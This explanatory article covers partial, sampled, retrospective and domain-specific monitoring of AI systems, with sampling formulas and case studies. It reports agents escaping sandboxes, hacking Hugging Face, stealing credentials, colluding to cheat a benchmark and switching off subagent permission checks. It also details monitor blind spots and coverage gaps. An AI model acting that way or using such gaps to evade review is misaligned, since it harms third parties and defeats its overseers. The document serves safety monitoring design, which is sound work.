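# Partial, random-sample, retrospective and domain-specific monitoring of AI systems

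## What partial monitoring is, and why complete real-time monitoring is rarely achieved

AI monitoring is the practice of examining what an AI system does in order to find and stop harmful or unwanted behaviour. That behaviour may start with a user, such as one who asks a chatbot for help with a weapon, or with the system itself. An AI agent, which is a model that carries out a task over many steps by running commands and using software tools, can delete files without being told to or break into a computer. These systems produce far more activity than the companies running them can examine closely, so the companies read only some of it, read it late, or look only for certain kinds of behaviour. Partial monitoring, in the broad sense, covers all of these.

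### How monitoring works

Each session with an AI system leaves a transcript of the instructions, outputs, tool use and, where the operator keeps it, the model's written reasoning. A monitor reads the transcript and flags it for further review if something looks wrong. The monitor can be a person or a simple program, but at the large AI companies it is usually another AI model. A reviewer then decides whether the flag is right, and if it is, somebody has to act on it by stopping the agent's run, closing an account or fixing a faulty setting. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the policy research organisation GovAI, describes this sequence for the agents that AI companies use in their own work. GovAI calls the practice "offline" because the monitor reads actions after the agent has carried them out, rather than intercepting them.

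Suppose a company's agents run 820 sessions in a day and its monitor reads 410 of them. Coverage, the share of all activity that reaches any monitor, is 50%. Ten of the 410 sessions are bad and the monitor flags eight of them, so its recall, the share of bad sessions it flags among those it reads, is 80%. It also flags four of the 400 harmless sessions, which is a false positive rate of 1%. If the unread half also contains ten bad sessions, the company has caught only eight of 20, or 40%, even though its monitor has 80% recall.

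Detection delay is the time between the start of bad behaviour and a responder learning of it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI incident in which an agent used the internet's address-lookup system to reach an outside chatbot. The company's monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, so the detection delay was about 18 minutes at most. Detection delay does not include the further two and a half hours that the run continued before anyone stopped it.

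GovAI wants companies to publish what share of model outputs they monitor and how long they take to detect an attack. As far as GovAI knows, only OpenAI and Anthropic have published anything about their offline monitoring, so most of the real figures describe those two companies.

### The four weaker regimes

Complete real-time monitoring would mean reading every transcript, on every subject, before or as each action takes effect. Partial, random-sample, retrospective and domain-specific monitoring each drop at least one of these requirements.

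Partial monitoring in the narrow sense leaves some activity unread, either by the operator's choice or because nobody noticed the gap. In early 2026 a staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and their safeguards, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the monitoring did not cover traffic from outside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and entirely missed the subagents that an agent gives parts of its work to. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI puts the unmonitored share of its own traffic below 0.1%.

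In probabilistic monitoring, the operator reviews a random sample of transcripts. Each transcript has a known chance of being reviewed, called the sampling rate. Because the selection is random, the operator can use the sample to estimate how common problems are in the rest. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends sampling even the cases that a monitor has passed as harmless, to estimate what the monitor misses without having people read every action.

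Retrospective monitoring means reviewing all or part of an AI system's activity after it happens. Offline monitoring is a mild form, with delays of minutes or days. A retrospective audit goes back much further, searching stored records for problems that nobody noticed at the time. Anthropic's search for models that had reached the open internet covered 481 million transcripts and flagged 9.2 million for closer review, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. In August, the search found an incident from January.

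Domain-specific monitoring covers only chosen subjects, settings or kinds of activity. Anthropic, for instance, runs classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) to catch requests about biological weapons. SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI made its updated monitoring standards mandatory for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and for evaluations, when these involve tools and a model at or above a set capability tier.

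Real systems mix all of this. The security blog ai.rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), gives the rates at which Anthropic's offline monitors read the company's internal traffic:

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share read |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with extended reasoning, from common agent software | Outputs only | All |
| Outputs with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Outputs only | 5% |
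| High-impact tool calls from common coding-agent software | Instructions and outputs | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Instructions and outputs | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Instructions and outputs | 0.02%, inconsistently |

So the monitoring is retrospective in every row, random in most, and heaviest in the settings where Anthropic expects an agent to do the most damage. It was also partial in a way the table does not show, because Anthropic did not log one employee's AI use. That employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started subagents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. People found out only because of the deletion. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. According to *Improving our alignment and security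 efforts*, Anthropic has since extended its offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents, so the table describes coverage as of August 2026.

Retrospective review can sometimes make up for a failure of real-time monitoring. From May 2025 to April 2026, the biological-weapons classifiers did not run on any traffic from the contractors who rate Anthropic's models, about 133 million exchanges. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* traces this to a single setting that turned off both blocking and the logging of flags. Because Anthropic had kept the raw transcripts, it could later review them with a newer model. According to ai.rud.is, that review flagged 62 transcripts, not counting deliberate tests, and found no evidence of concerning misuse in them.

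### Why complete monitoring falls short

The most obvious obstacle is cost. A monitor that is itself a large AI model uses computing power on every transcript it reads. Charnock and colleagues note that running the most capable monitors on all traffic is very costly, so developers often apply cheap monitors broadly and save the strong ones for riskier activity. This leaves gaps in coverage. In July 2026, OpenAI's own models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during tests that OpenAI's reasoning monitors did not cover. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the extra computing for OpenAI's safety monitoring at 20% during development. Detailed analysis costs far more. When the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident, their AI-assisted analysis of about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million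 message-board entries cost roughly $400,000.

Reading an action before it takes effect also makes the agent wait. Pistillo and colleagues say that monitors that block actions generally stop one action at a time, and that agents can and do keep looking for a way around them. A monitor that blocked more aggressively could cut off these repeated attempts, but would plausibly add more delay. Putting a person in the loop is slower still, and Anthropic reports that Claude sessions already spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Offline monitoring avoids this delay, but the harm may be done before anyone reads about it.

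Reviewer capacity is another limit. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week on its most-used internal platform. Automated filters and AI-written summaries narrow these down, and people read about 50. Pistillo and colleagues consider an incident that produces 5,000 flags. At 50 a week, clearing the queue would take almost two years, though they acknowledge that reviewers could work faster in an emergency. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) advises operators to set a maximum load per reviewer in advance. If the load exceeds that maximum, the system must slow down, pause its low-priority agents or add reviewers. The framework also accepts that low-risk, reversible actions may not need human review.

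Better monitors would help less than one might expect, because harmful sessions are so rare. Take another invented case: a service handles 10 million sessions a day and 10 of them are harmful. Its monitor reads everything and has perfect recall, so it flags all 10. Its false positive rate is 0.1%, which sounds excellent, but 0.1% of the 9,999,990 harmless sessions is about 10,000. The reviewers therefore receive about 10,000 false alarms along with the 10 real cases. At five minutes per flag the pile comes to more than 830 hours of reading, a full day's work for over 100 people, nearly all of it spent on nothing. The general formula is

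share of flags that are real = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the base rate (the share of sessions that are harmful, here one in a million), r is recall and f is the false positive rate. With b this small, f settles almost everything. For even half of the flags to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in a million, a thousandfold improvement on a monitor that already looked good.

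Monitoring fewer sessions does not change the ratio of false alarms to real cases either. If the service monitored a random 1% of its sessions, it would get about 100 false alarms a day and, on average, one real case every ten days. The assumed false positive rate of 0.1% is plausible, since Anthropic's monitors flag one to two transcripts in every thousand. Some of those flags are correct, but when bad sessions are rare, the flag rate is close to the false positive rate.

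Some customers have agreements that prevent an AI company from keeping their prompts and responses. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes one such arrangement, in which the company keeps neither after processing a request and its staff cannot review them. OpenAI's developer documentation says these customers' content is also excluded from its abuse-monitoring logs. Anthropic has similar arrangements with some business customers, but it keeps the results of its safety classifiers and makes exceptions for legal duties and for combating misuse. Under these contracts, automated checks can still read each request in real time, but the company cannot search the content later or have a person review it. Patterns can also go unnoticed. OpenAI acknowledges that its existing checks on this traffic judge each interaction alone, while some serious risks are visible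 only across several.

In August 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI took opposite approaches to data retention. Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention policy for business customers who want its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). In its risk report, as described in The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, Anthropic predicted that customers used to having nothing stored would dislike the rule, and that its business could suffer, especially if competitors did not follow. OpenAI's alternative lets automated systems look across related interactions, in storage that the customer controls or holds the keys to, and sends OpenAI only a limited signal about the kind of activity involved. This protects the content, but OpenAI's staff cannot open a flagged transcript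 to check whether it is one of the false alarms discussed above unless the customer chooses to share it.

None of these measures covers a model that runs on somebody else's computer. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone with suitable hardware can run it privately, and no transcript need go to the developer or anyone else. Central coverage is then zero, and spending more on monitors does not raise it. These models are not necessarily weak. One blogger, writing on ai.rud.is, considers GLM 5.3, which circulates freely, as capable as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers by invitation only, though the gap in coverage exists whether or not that is true. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) makes the broader point that no single actor has complete visibility into a complex AI system, since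 internal teams have the deepest technical access, while outside researchers and users often see behaviour that never appears in controlled tests.

### The case against sampling agents

Reading a random sample seems a natural fallback when nobody can read everything, but one objection is that sampling cannot work for agents at all, because the harm can happen between samples. A chatbot's bad answers tend to recur across many users, so a modest sample will eventually include some, whereas an agent could wipe a database or publish malicious code in a single unread session.

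Recent experience partly supports this view. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says that the persistence of long-running models gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions. Limited internal use of one such model produced new kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment tests had not caught, and OpenAI paused access to it. ai.rud.is points out that the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its own risk rating all happened in the traffic where only 0.2% of sessions are sampled. Whether the objection defeats sampling in general depends on how many sessions the bad behaviour touches, what share of those sessions a monitor reads, and how long the harm window lasts, meaning the time from the start of the behaviour until nobody can prevent the harm.

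## Deciding what must be caught and how soon

An operator who cannot read everything has to decide which harms the monitoring must catch, and how quickly, before deciding how much to read. A weekly review may be enough to catch a slow rise in careless behaviour, but it would come too late to save a database that an agent wipes between reviews. The design therefore starts with a list of the harms that matter, sorted by whether the behaviour repeats, whether it leaves a lasting trace, and how long the harm window is.

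### Sorting the harms

A monitor has only one chance to catch an act that happens once, but it has more chances when the act is repeated. For example, it can miss most of a fraudster's scam letters and still catch the account.

A lasting trace is anything a reviewer can still find weeks later, such as a stored transcript, altered code, a new user account or a copied file. The trace doesn't have to be in the AI system's own records. If an agent slips a flaw into a program, a later code review can find it even if nobody kept the transcript.

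The harm window sets the deadline for catching a problem. It may be a second for a destructive command, or months for a hidden flaw in unreleased software. A cautious operator plans for the shortest plausible window.

When a single act can do its harm within seconds, reviewing it afterwards is too late, so the operator has to check the action before it takes effect or withhold permission to take it. Behaviour that repeats, leaves records and does its damage over months can be left to a small sample or a quarterly audit. Tampering with code may happen only once, so a small random sample will probably miss it. But it leaves a trace, and there is often a long time to catch it before it does harm, so searching all recent code changes before each release could still find it in time.

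The table below applies this to five cases. Partial monitoring here means reading everything in some settings, such as one product, and nothing in others. The partial and domain-specific monitors read sessions as they happen, the random sample of about 1% of sessions is read within a day, and the audit comes weeks later.

| Case | Partial monitoring | Random sample | Retrospective audit | Domain-specific monitoring |
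|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated misuse by one account | Catches the account if it uses a monitored product; misses it elsewhere | Will probably catch a heavy user in the end; may miss a light one, or a pattern that only shows across sessions | Can link the sessions and reconstruct the history; cannot undo the early misuse | Catches misuse in the chosen subjects, often at the first attempt; misses all other subjects |
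| A single irreversible act | Can prevent it only in a monitored setting, and only by checking the action first | Almost always misses it | Can explain what happened; cannot prevent it | Can block a type of act that the operator foresaw; misses the unforeseen |
| Slow drift in a model's behaviour | Shows drift in the settings it reads; says nothing reliable about the rest | Can measure the trend; cannot measure very rare behaviour | Can apply one monitor to old and new records and date the change; cannot recover the time lost | Shows drift within the chosen subjects only |
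| Tampering with code that stays in the codebase | Catches it if the coding tool is monitored; misses changes that arrive by another route | Usually misses the one session that matters | Can find the change in the transcripts or the code, perhaps before anyone runs it; cannot undo harm from code already in use | Suits this case well if code changes are the domain; misses flaws that look like ordinary mistakes |
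| A break-in from a test environment | Misses it entirely if tests are the unmonitored part | May catch it if many sessions take part and the window is longer than a day; misses a quick break-in by one agent | Can trace the route and guide the clean-up; cannot prevent the break-in | Can raise the alarm in time if test environments are in scope; otherwise misses it |

Random sampling works best for detecting slow drift because drift is a change in how often a behavior occurs, and a monitor that checks only alarming sessions cannot measure that rate. Catching a single irreversible act in time depends entirely on whether the operator foresaw it and set up a check that runs before it.

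### The Hugging Face intrusion

The break-in from a test environment happened at OpenAI in July 2026, while the company was testing how well its models could hack. In the evaluation, called ExploitGym, an agent has to find and exploit a software flaw. The agents ran in sandboxes, isolated computers meant to keep them off the open internet, and OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks before the incident, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed among themselves came from those 198.

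Agents that got stuck escaped their sandboxes to look for answers on the internet, and guessed that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might have them. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* puts their internet access at 00:06 UTC on 8 July and the first breach of Hugging Face at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. By 13 July the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, taken credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an improvised message board to help one another cheat, and 700 of them joined the attack, according to Greenblatt (2026), one of three outside investigators. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the incident was still the most severe activity of its kind that the company had found as of September.

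OpenAI was already using reasoning monitors on many models in training and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, citing an OpenAI staff member, that models under evaluation ran on a separate system, which the company did not monitor by default.

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. It disclosed the attack publicly on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and the next day OpenAI got in touch, as a customer, to ask whether its data was affected. OpenAI's response started with an alert at 12:03 on 19 July from a security tool that had detected odd account activity inside OpenAI's systems. That was eleven and a half days after the agents had reached the internet and more than eight days after the first breach of Hugging Face. Even then OpenAI did not know that its own agents were the attackers. On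 20 July its staff asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials they had found while investigating. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, they realised that both companies were looking at the same incident only when they learned that Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials because of the attack.

Staff had noticed parts of the problem much earlier. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator access to an internal service. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed the tests on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had escaped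 again.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, interprets the earlier sightings as evidence that an OpenAI team decided not to halt the work or tell anyone higher up. OpenAI says only that the significance of the messages was not apparent to the leaders responsible for detection and response. On either account, staff needed a rule about who must be told of such an alert and who may stop a run, and more monitoring would not have fixed this part of the failure. OpenAI has since adopted a rule for its most severe alerts, under which responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false.

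OpenAI later replayed the incident through its improved, multi-layer monitoring. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) reports that this monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

This is good evidence that coverage was the main gap, since no such monitor was reading these sessions in July. It is weaker evidence about recall. For its reviews of old records, OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour. If the replayed system shares those improvements, it was more likely to catch this incident than an unfamiliar one. The replay also cannot show whether anyone would have acted on the alert, and nobody stopped the run after the alert of 27 June.

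### What late detection can still do

Detection can stop a harm, limit its spread, reveal who or what caused it, guide the repair, and show how common the problem is. When detection is delayed, the chance to stop the harm is lost first. For example, once the agents had copied Hugging Face's private code, discovering this later could not make the code private again.

Limiting the spread is still possible after that, but it gets harder as time passes. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left behind on 13 July, and used it to regain administrator access inside the company. If OpenAI had found the intrusion within a day or two, it could have removed this material before the later agents found it.

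Unwanted behaviour can also spread through training. OpenAI found that during one of the training runs behind the main model, agents had received rewards for probing systems outside their task, which could make later agents more likely to do the same. After the incident, OpenAI stopped training and running that model and others derived from it. Its staff reported that the whole family of models had been shut down by 23 July, but then found one more version and shut it down on 29 July.

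Investigators can still find the cause for as long as the records last. OpenAI made the connection partly because credentials in its files matched ones that Hugging Face knew an attacker had taken, and because the same outside account turned up in both companies' investigations. The outside investigators could also reconstruct a good deal weeks later. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. They found that the agents had developed a way to cheat on ExploitGym within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it. But according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, so their counts leave out the message board's first weeks in May and June.

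Late detection is nearly as useful for repair as early detection, at least for damage that people can reverse. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. OpenAI also reported the software flaws to the vendor, which helps other companies that use the same product. Repair can destroy evidence, however. When OpenAI rebuilt the damaged service in early July, the rebuild wiped the agents' message board, although staff had first preserved the old storage.

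Delay can sometimes improve an estimate of how common a problem is, because a newer monitor can be applied to old records. OpenAI did this with millions of past runs. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly flat, while the rate of serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to, rose sharply. A monitor that graded the severity of incidents as well as counting them could have shown this trend during training, before OpenAI put the resulting model into hacking tests.

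So a retrospective audit can be worth doing even when it cannot prevent the harm it finds. An operator should say in advance which of these benefits each part of the monitoring is meant to provide. Otherwise, the operator could easily count an audit that explains last month's break-in as protection against the next one.

### From a review schedule to a chance of success

For harms that the monitoring must actually prevent, the operator needs to know how often to review. Suppose reviewers read all new records every τ hours, and the harm follows T hours after the bad behaviour starts. If the behaviour starts at a random moment, the wait until the next review is equally likely to be anything between zero and τ hours. The review comes in time if that wait is shorter than T. When T is smaller than τ, the probability of this is T/τ, and when T is at least τ it is certain. Multiplying this by the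 reviewers' recall gives

chance of catching it in time = recall × min(1, T/τ)

With the 30-hour window from OpenAI's replay and perfect recall, a daily review (τ = 24) is always in time, while a weekly review (τ = 168) has a 30/168 chance, or about 18%, of being in time. If recall is 80%, the chance of timely detection falls to 80% for the daily review and 14% for the weekly one.

In this example, the weekly reviewers would gain little from a better monitor. Raising recall from 80% to 100% lifts their chance of success only from 14% to 18%, while switching to daily review with the old monitor lifts it to 80%. Once the interval is shorter than the window, only higher recall improves the chance in this formula, and reviewing more often adds nothing. An operator can also calculate the review interval needed to reach a target. With a recall of 90% and a 30-hour window, an 80% chance of success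 requires a review at least about every 34 hours (0.9 × 30 / 0.8).

Choosing T is the hard part, because one incident can contain several harms, each with its own window. The next table uses times from OpenAI's technical report and counts from 00:06 on 8 July, when the agents reached the internet. The percentages assume perfect recall and complete coverage, neither of which OpenAI had.

| Harm | Hours after internet access | Chance that a weekly review comes first |
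|---|---|---|
| Agents run code in a customer's application at Modal, a cloud computing company | 32 | 19% |
| Agents first extract secrets from Hugging Face | 77 | 46% |
| Agents first run commands on Hugging Face's servers | 88 | 52% |
| Agents download Hugging Face's private code | 121 | 72% |
| Agents take control of a host machine in OpenAI's research cluster | 280 | 100% |

A daily review would have come before all five. A weekly review would probably have come too late for the Modal customer, but it would have had about an even chance of preventing the Hugging Face breach and would certainly have come before the events of 19 July. So a review that misses the first deadline may still be worth having.

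The 77-hour window for Hugging Face is much longer than the 30 hours in the replay. OpenAI's replay apparently counts from a later escape, on the night of 9 July. If the lead was only a little over 30 hours, the alert would have come in time for Hugging Face but about half a day too late for the Modal customer. A claim that monitoring would have caught something in time therefore needs to specify the harm and the time from which the hours are counted.

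The formula also assumes that trouble starts at a time unrelated to the review schedule. Reviewers who read the records every weekday morning leave a 72-hour gap between Friday and Monday. If trouble with a 30-hour window starts at a random moment in that gap, they have a 42% chance of reading about it in time. The agents' main activity at Hugging Face fell on a weekend, 11 and 12 July.

Finally, people need time to act. If they take *a* hours to stop the activity after a review flags it, the useful window is *T* − *a*, and if *a* is longer than *T*, the chance is zero. On 19 July, OpenAI's responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. Before then, agents read 956 stored secrets and took control of the host machine listed in the last row of the table. A similar lag would cut a 30-hour window to about 24.4 hours, which leaves a daily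 review almost no margin and lowers the figure for a weekly review from 18% to about 15%.

OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors surface something concerning. Responders then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they should pause the activity, for a total of about an hour. That is short compared with a window of 30 hours, but an agent that needs only ten minutes to do its damage would finish before the pause.

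## Setting a random sampling rate

Frequent reviews help only if they include the bad sessions, and a random sample leaves most sessions unread. How much this matters depends mainly on how many sessions are bad.

### The chance of catching at least one

Suppose a monitor reads a random sample of sessions at sampling rate s, with recall r. The chance of catching any particular bad session is then s × r, and the chance of missing it is 1 − sr. If there are k bad sessions, and the result for one has no bearing on the others, the chance of missing all of them is (1 − sr) multiplied by itself k times. So

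chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − sr)^k

With a sampling rate of 5% and a recall of 80%, the chance of catching any one bad session, sr, is 4%. The operator then has an even chance of catching at least one if there are 17 bad sessions, and a 95% chance if there are 74. The 80% recall is in line with the catch rates above 80% that Anthropic has reported, according to Charnock and colleagues.

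Vets use the same formula to decide how many animals to test. *Scientific Opinion on the assessment of the control measures*, which deals with foot-and-mouth disease, calculates the chance that one skin sample reveals the disease by multiplying the probability that the chosen animal is infected by the probability that the laboratory test detects the infection.

Sampling can therefore be useful for catching repeated misbehavior by agents. If a model misbehaves in 74 sessions out of a million, a 5% sample will very probably include a case and detect it. But sampling offers almost no protection against an agent that wipes a database once. The chance of noticing is 4%, and even reading every session would raise it only to 80%.

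The next table applies the formula to the rates at which Anthropic's offline monitors read the company's internal traffic in August 2026. It assumes 80% recall and treats each rate as the chance that the monitor reads a whole session.

| Share read | Chance of catching a single bad session | Bad sessions needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (high-impact tool calls from common coding-agent software) | 20% | 14 |
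| 5% (outputs with extended reasoning and signs of tool use) | 4% | 74 |
| 0.2% (other traffic with signs of tool use) | 0.16% | about 1,900 |
| 0.02% (everything else) | 0.016% | about 18,700 |

The cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating happened in traffic sampled at 0.2%, where a single bad session had about a 1 in 600 chance of being caught. The break-in at Hugging Face, by contrast, involved about 700 agents. By the formula, OpenAI would have had a 67% chance of catching at least one of them if it had sampled those test runs at 0.2%, and a practically 100% chance at 5%.

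An operator can also run the calculation backwards. To have a chance c of catching at least one of k bad sessions, the sampling rate must be

s = (1 − (1 − c)^(1/k)) / r

To have a 95% chance of catching the behaviour at least once, a monitor with 80% recall must read 0.37% of all sessions if the behaviour occurs in 1,000 sessions, 7.3% if it occurs in 50, and 32% if it occurs in ten. If it occurs in two, the monitor must read 97%, and if it occurs in only one, the monitor cannot reach a 95% chance even by reading every session.

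If the operator wants to prevent a harm, k should count only the bad sessions that happen early enough for someone to respond. If an agent misbehaves ten times a day and the damage becomes permanent after three days, k is at most 30, however long the misbehaviour continues. A 5% sample then has about a 71% chance of catching the misbehaviour in time, or less if the reviews come late.

### What a clean sample proves

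Many samples will contain no serious cases, and the operator then has to decide how much comfort to take from that. If a share p of all sessions is bad, each review turns up a bad one with probability rp, and n reviews all come back clean with probability (1 − rp)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives, to a close approximation,

95% upper bound on the rate = 3 / (rn)

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If the true rate were above the bound, a sample this size would contain at least one bad case more than 95% of the time.

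When r is 1, this is the "rule of three", which the statisticians Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues used it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to warn fellow surgeons about small studies. They looked at published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. Depending on the size of the series, those records were compatible with a true rate of up to 4 in 1,000 operations or up to 120 in 1,000.

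Suppose an operator reviews 60,000 random sessions at 80% recall and finds nothing bad. The upper bound on the rate of bad sessions is 3 / (0.8 × 60,000), or 1 in 16,000. The review shows that bad sessions are rare, but the invented service, which handles 10 million sessions a day, could still have up to 625 of them daily.

The bound on the rate of bad sessions depends on the number of reviews and hardly at all on the share of traffic they represent. Sixty thousand clean reviews give the same bound of 1 in 16,000 whether the service handles 600,000 sessions or 10 million. The chance of catching a campaign of 50 bad sessions does depend on the share, which is 10% for the smaller service and 0.6% for the larger one. If an operator's traffic doubles, the same number of reviews is enough to bound the rate, but the operator must double them to keep the same chance of catching a small campaign.

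An AI monitor with a false positive rate of 0.1% would flag about 60 harmless sessions among the 60,000, and somebody has to check each one before declaring the sample clean.

Recall matters just as much, and it can be far below 80%. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) describes AI scanners built to look for four kinds of flaw in tests of AI agents, such as tasks where the agent can simply find the answer. Measured against human graders' judgments, recall ranged from 93% for one model looking for guessable answers to 17% for another looking for broken tools, with wide margins of error. At 17% recall, the 60,000 clean reviews would support a bound of only about 1 in 3,400. Mohl and colleagues therefore plan larger samples for weaker scanners. To rule out a flaw rate of 5%, they ask for about 75 clean transcripts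 from reviewers with 80% recall, or about 120 from a scanner with 50%.

*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports a much larger clean record, in which the company's monitor checked tens of millions of agent runs over five months without raising an alert of the highest severity. Assuming 10 million runs and 80% recall, the rule of three would put the rate of such severe behaviour below 1 in 2.6 million. That figure deserves little weight because nobody can know that the monitor has 80% recall for behaviour it has never flagged in real use. The record also covers only OpenAI's standard internal coding agents, and a random sample supports conclusions only about the traffic it came from, so the figure would not apply to test runs like those behind the Hugging Face break-in.

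Reusing the bound as an estimate is also risky. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that upper bounds chosen out of caution can backfire when people use them in later decisions, and that it is better to combine the data with whatever else is known about the risk. An operator who hires enough reviewers for 625 bad sessions a day, when the true number is probably much lower, may be taking those people away from a more serious problem. However, no neutral estimate can replace the bound. Two standard priors that assume little about the rate, the uniform and the Jeffreys, turn the same 60,000 clean reviews into estimates of about 1 in 48,000 and 1 in 96,000. The choice between them has to rest on evidence from earlier models or similar products, because the sample can't show which is better.

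### Very rare events

Random sampling will probably miss the rarest harms even when the operator reviews many sessions. If one session in a million is catastrophic, 100,000 random reviews have only about a 10% chance of including one (1 − 0.999999^100,000 is 9.5%). With 80% recall, the chance of flagging one is under 8%, and the operator would need about 3.7 million reviews for a 95% chance of flagging at least one.

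Mohl and colleagues call it functionally impossible to rule out very low rates of flawed runs without an extremely large sample. They consider this a minor problem because a few flawed runs hardly change a benchmark score. But if an operator's agents can delete customers' data, even a few flawed runs could do serious harm.

In testing, researchers can use importance sampling to estimate a rare failure rate from far fewer runs, as in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026). They draw outputs from a process that fails more often than the real model does, then weight each result to correct for the difference. The method requires generating new outputs for a chosen prompt. Someone reading records of past activity can't make failures more common, but can read more of the traffic where they seem most likely, alongside the random sample.

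### Noticing a change

Slow drift is the case that suits random sampling best, but even here the numbers are larger than many people would guess. Suppose 1 session in 10,000 shows some careless behaviour, and the operator wants to know if a new model doubles that to 2 in 10,000. Chance alone makes the count go up and down, so the operator has to accept some risk of error in both directions. A common choice is at most a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and a 90% chance of an alarm when the rate really has doubled. If the old rate p₀ is known and p₁ is the new one, the number of reviews is approximately

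n = (1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.282 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₁ − p₀)²

where 1.645 and 1.282 are the values of the normal distribution that go with 5% and 90%. This comes to roughly 120,000 reviews. At the old rate they would contain about 12 bad sessions, and at the new rate about 24. With numbers this small the normal approximation is slightly off, and an exact calculation gives about 124,000 reviews, with an alarm at 19 bad sessions or more.

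That assumes perfect recall. If the monitor detects only 80% of the bad sessions in both periods, the requirement rises to about 150,000 reviews. It rises further if the operator doesn't know the old rate and has to sample the earlier period too. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (Stevenson, 2021) gives a formula for comparing two groups in studies of animal disease. By that formula, the operator would then need about 257,000 reviews in each period, even with perfect recall.

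Common problems and large changes are much easier to detect. Detecting a doubling from 1% to 2% takes only about 1,200 reviews if the baseline is known, and detecting a tenfold jump from 1 to 10 in 10,000 takes about 5,000. Detecting a rise from one to two in a million would take 12 million. The number of reviews needed also determines how long detection takes. An operator who reviews 10,000 random sessions a week needs about 12 weeks to notice a doubling from 1 to 2 in 10,000, and by then the new model may be in wide use.

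Frequent testing and changes in the monitor can both produce a false trend. An operator who runs a separate test each month, with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* lists a new model, a new reading of the grading instructions and a different mix of cases among the reasons AI judges drift. If the monitor changes between the two periods being compared, the operator should run the new version on a sample of the old records before concluding that the agents have changed.

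### Choosing what to sample

So far the unit of sampling has been the session, but an operator could also sample single actions, whole accounts or whole projects. This choice can affect the result more than a modest change in the sampling rate.

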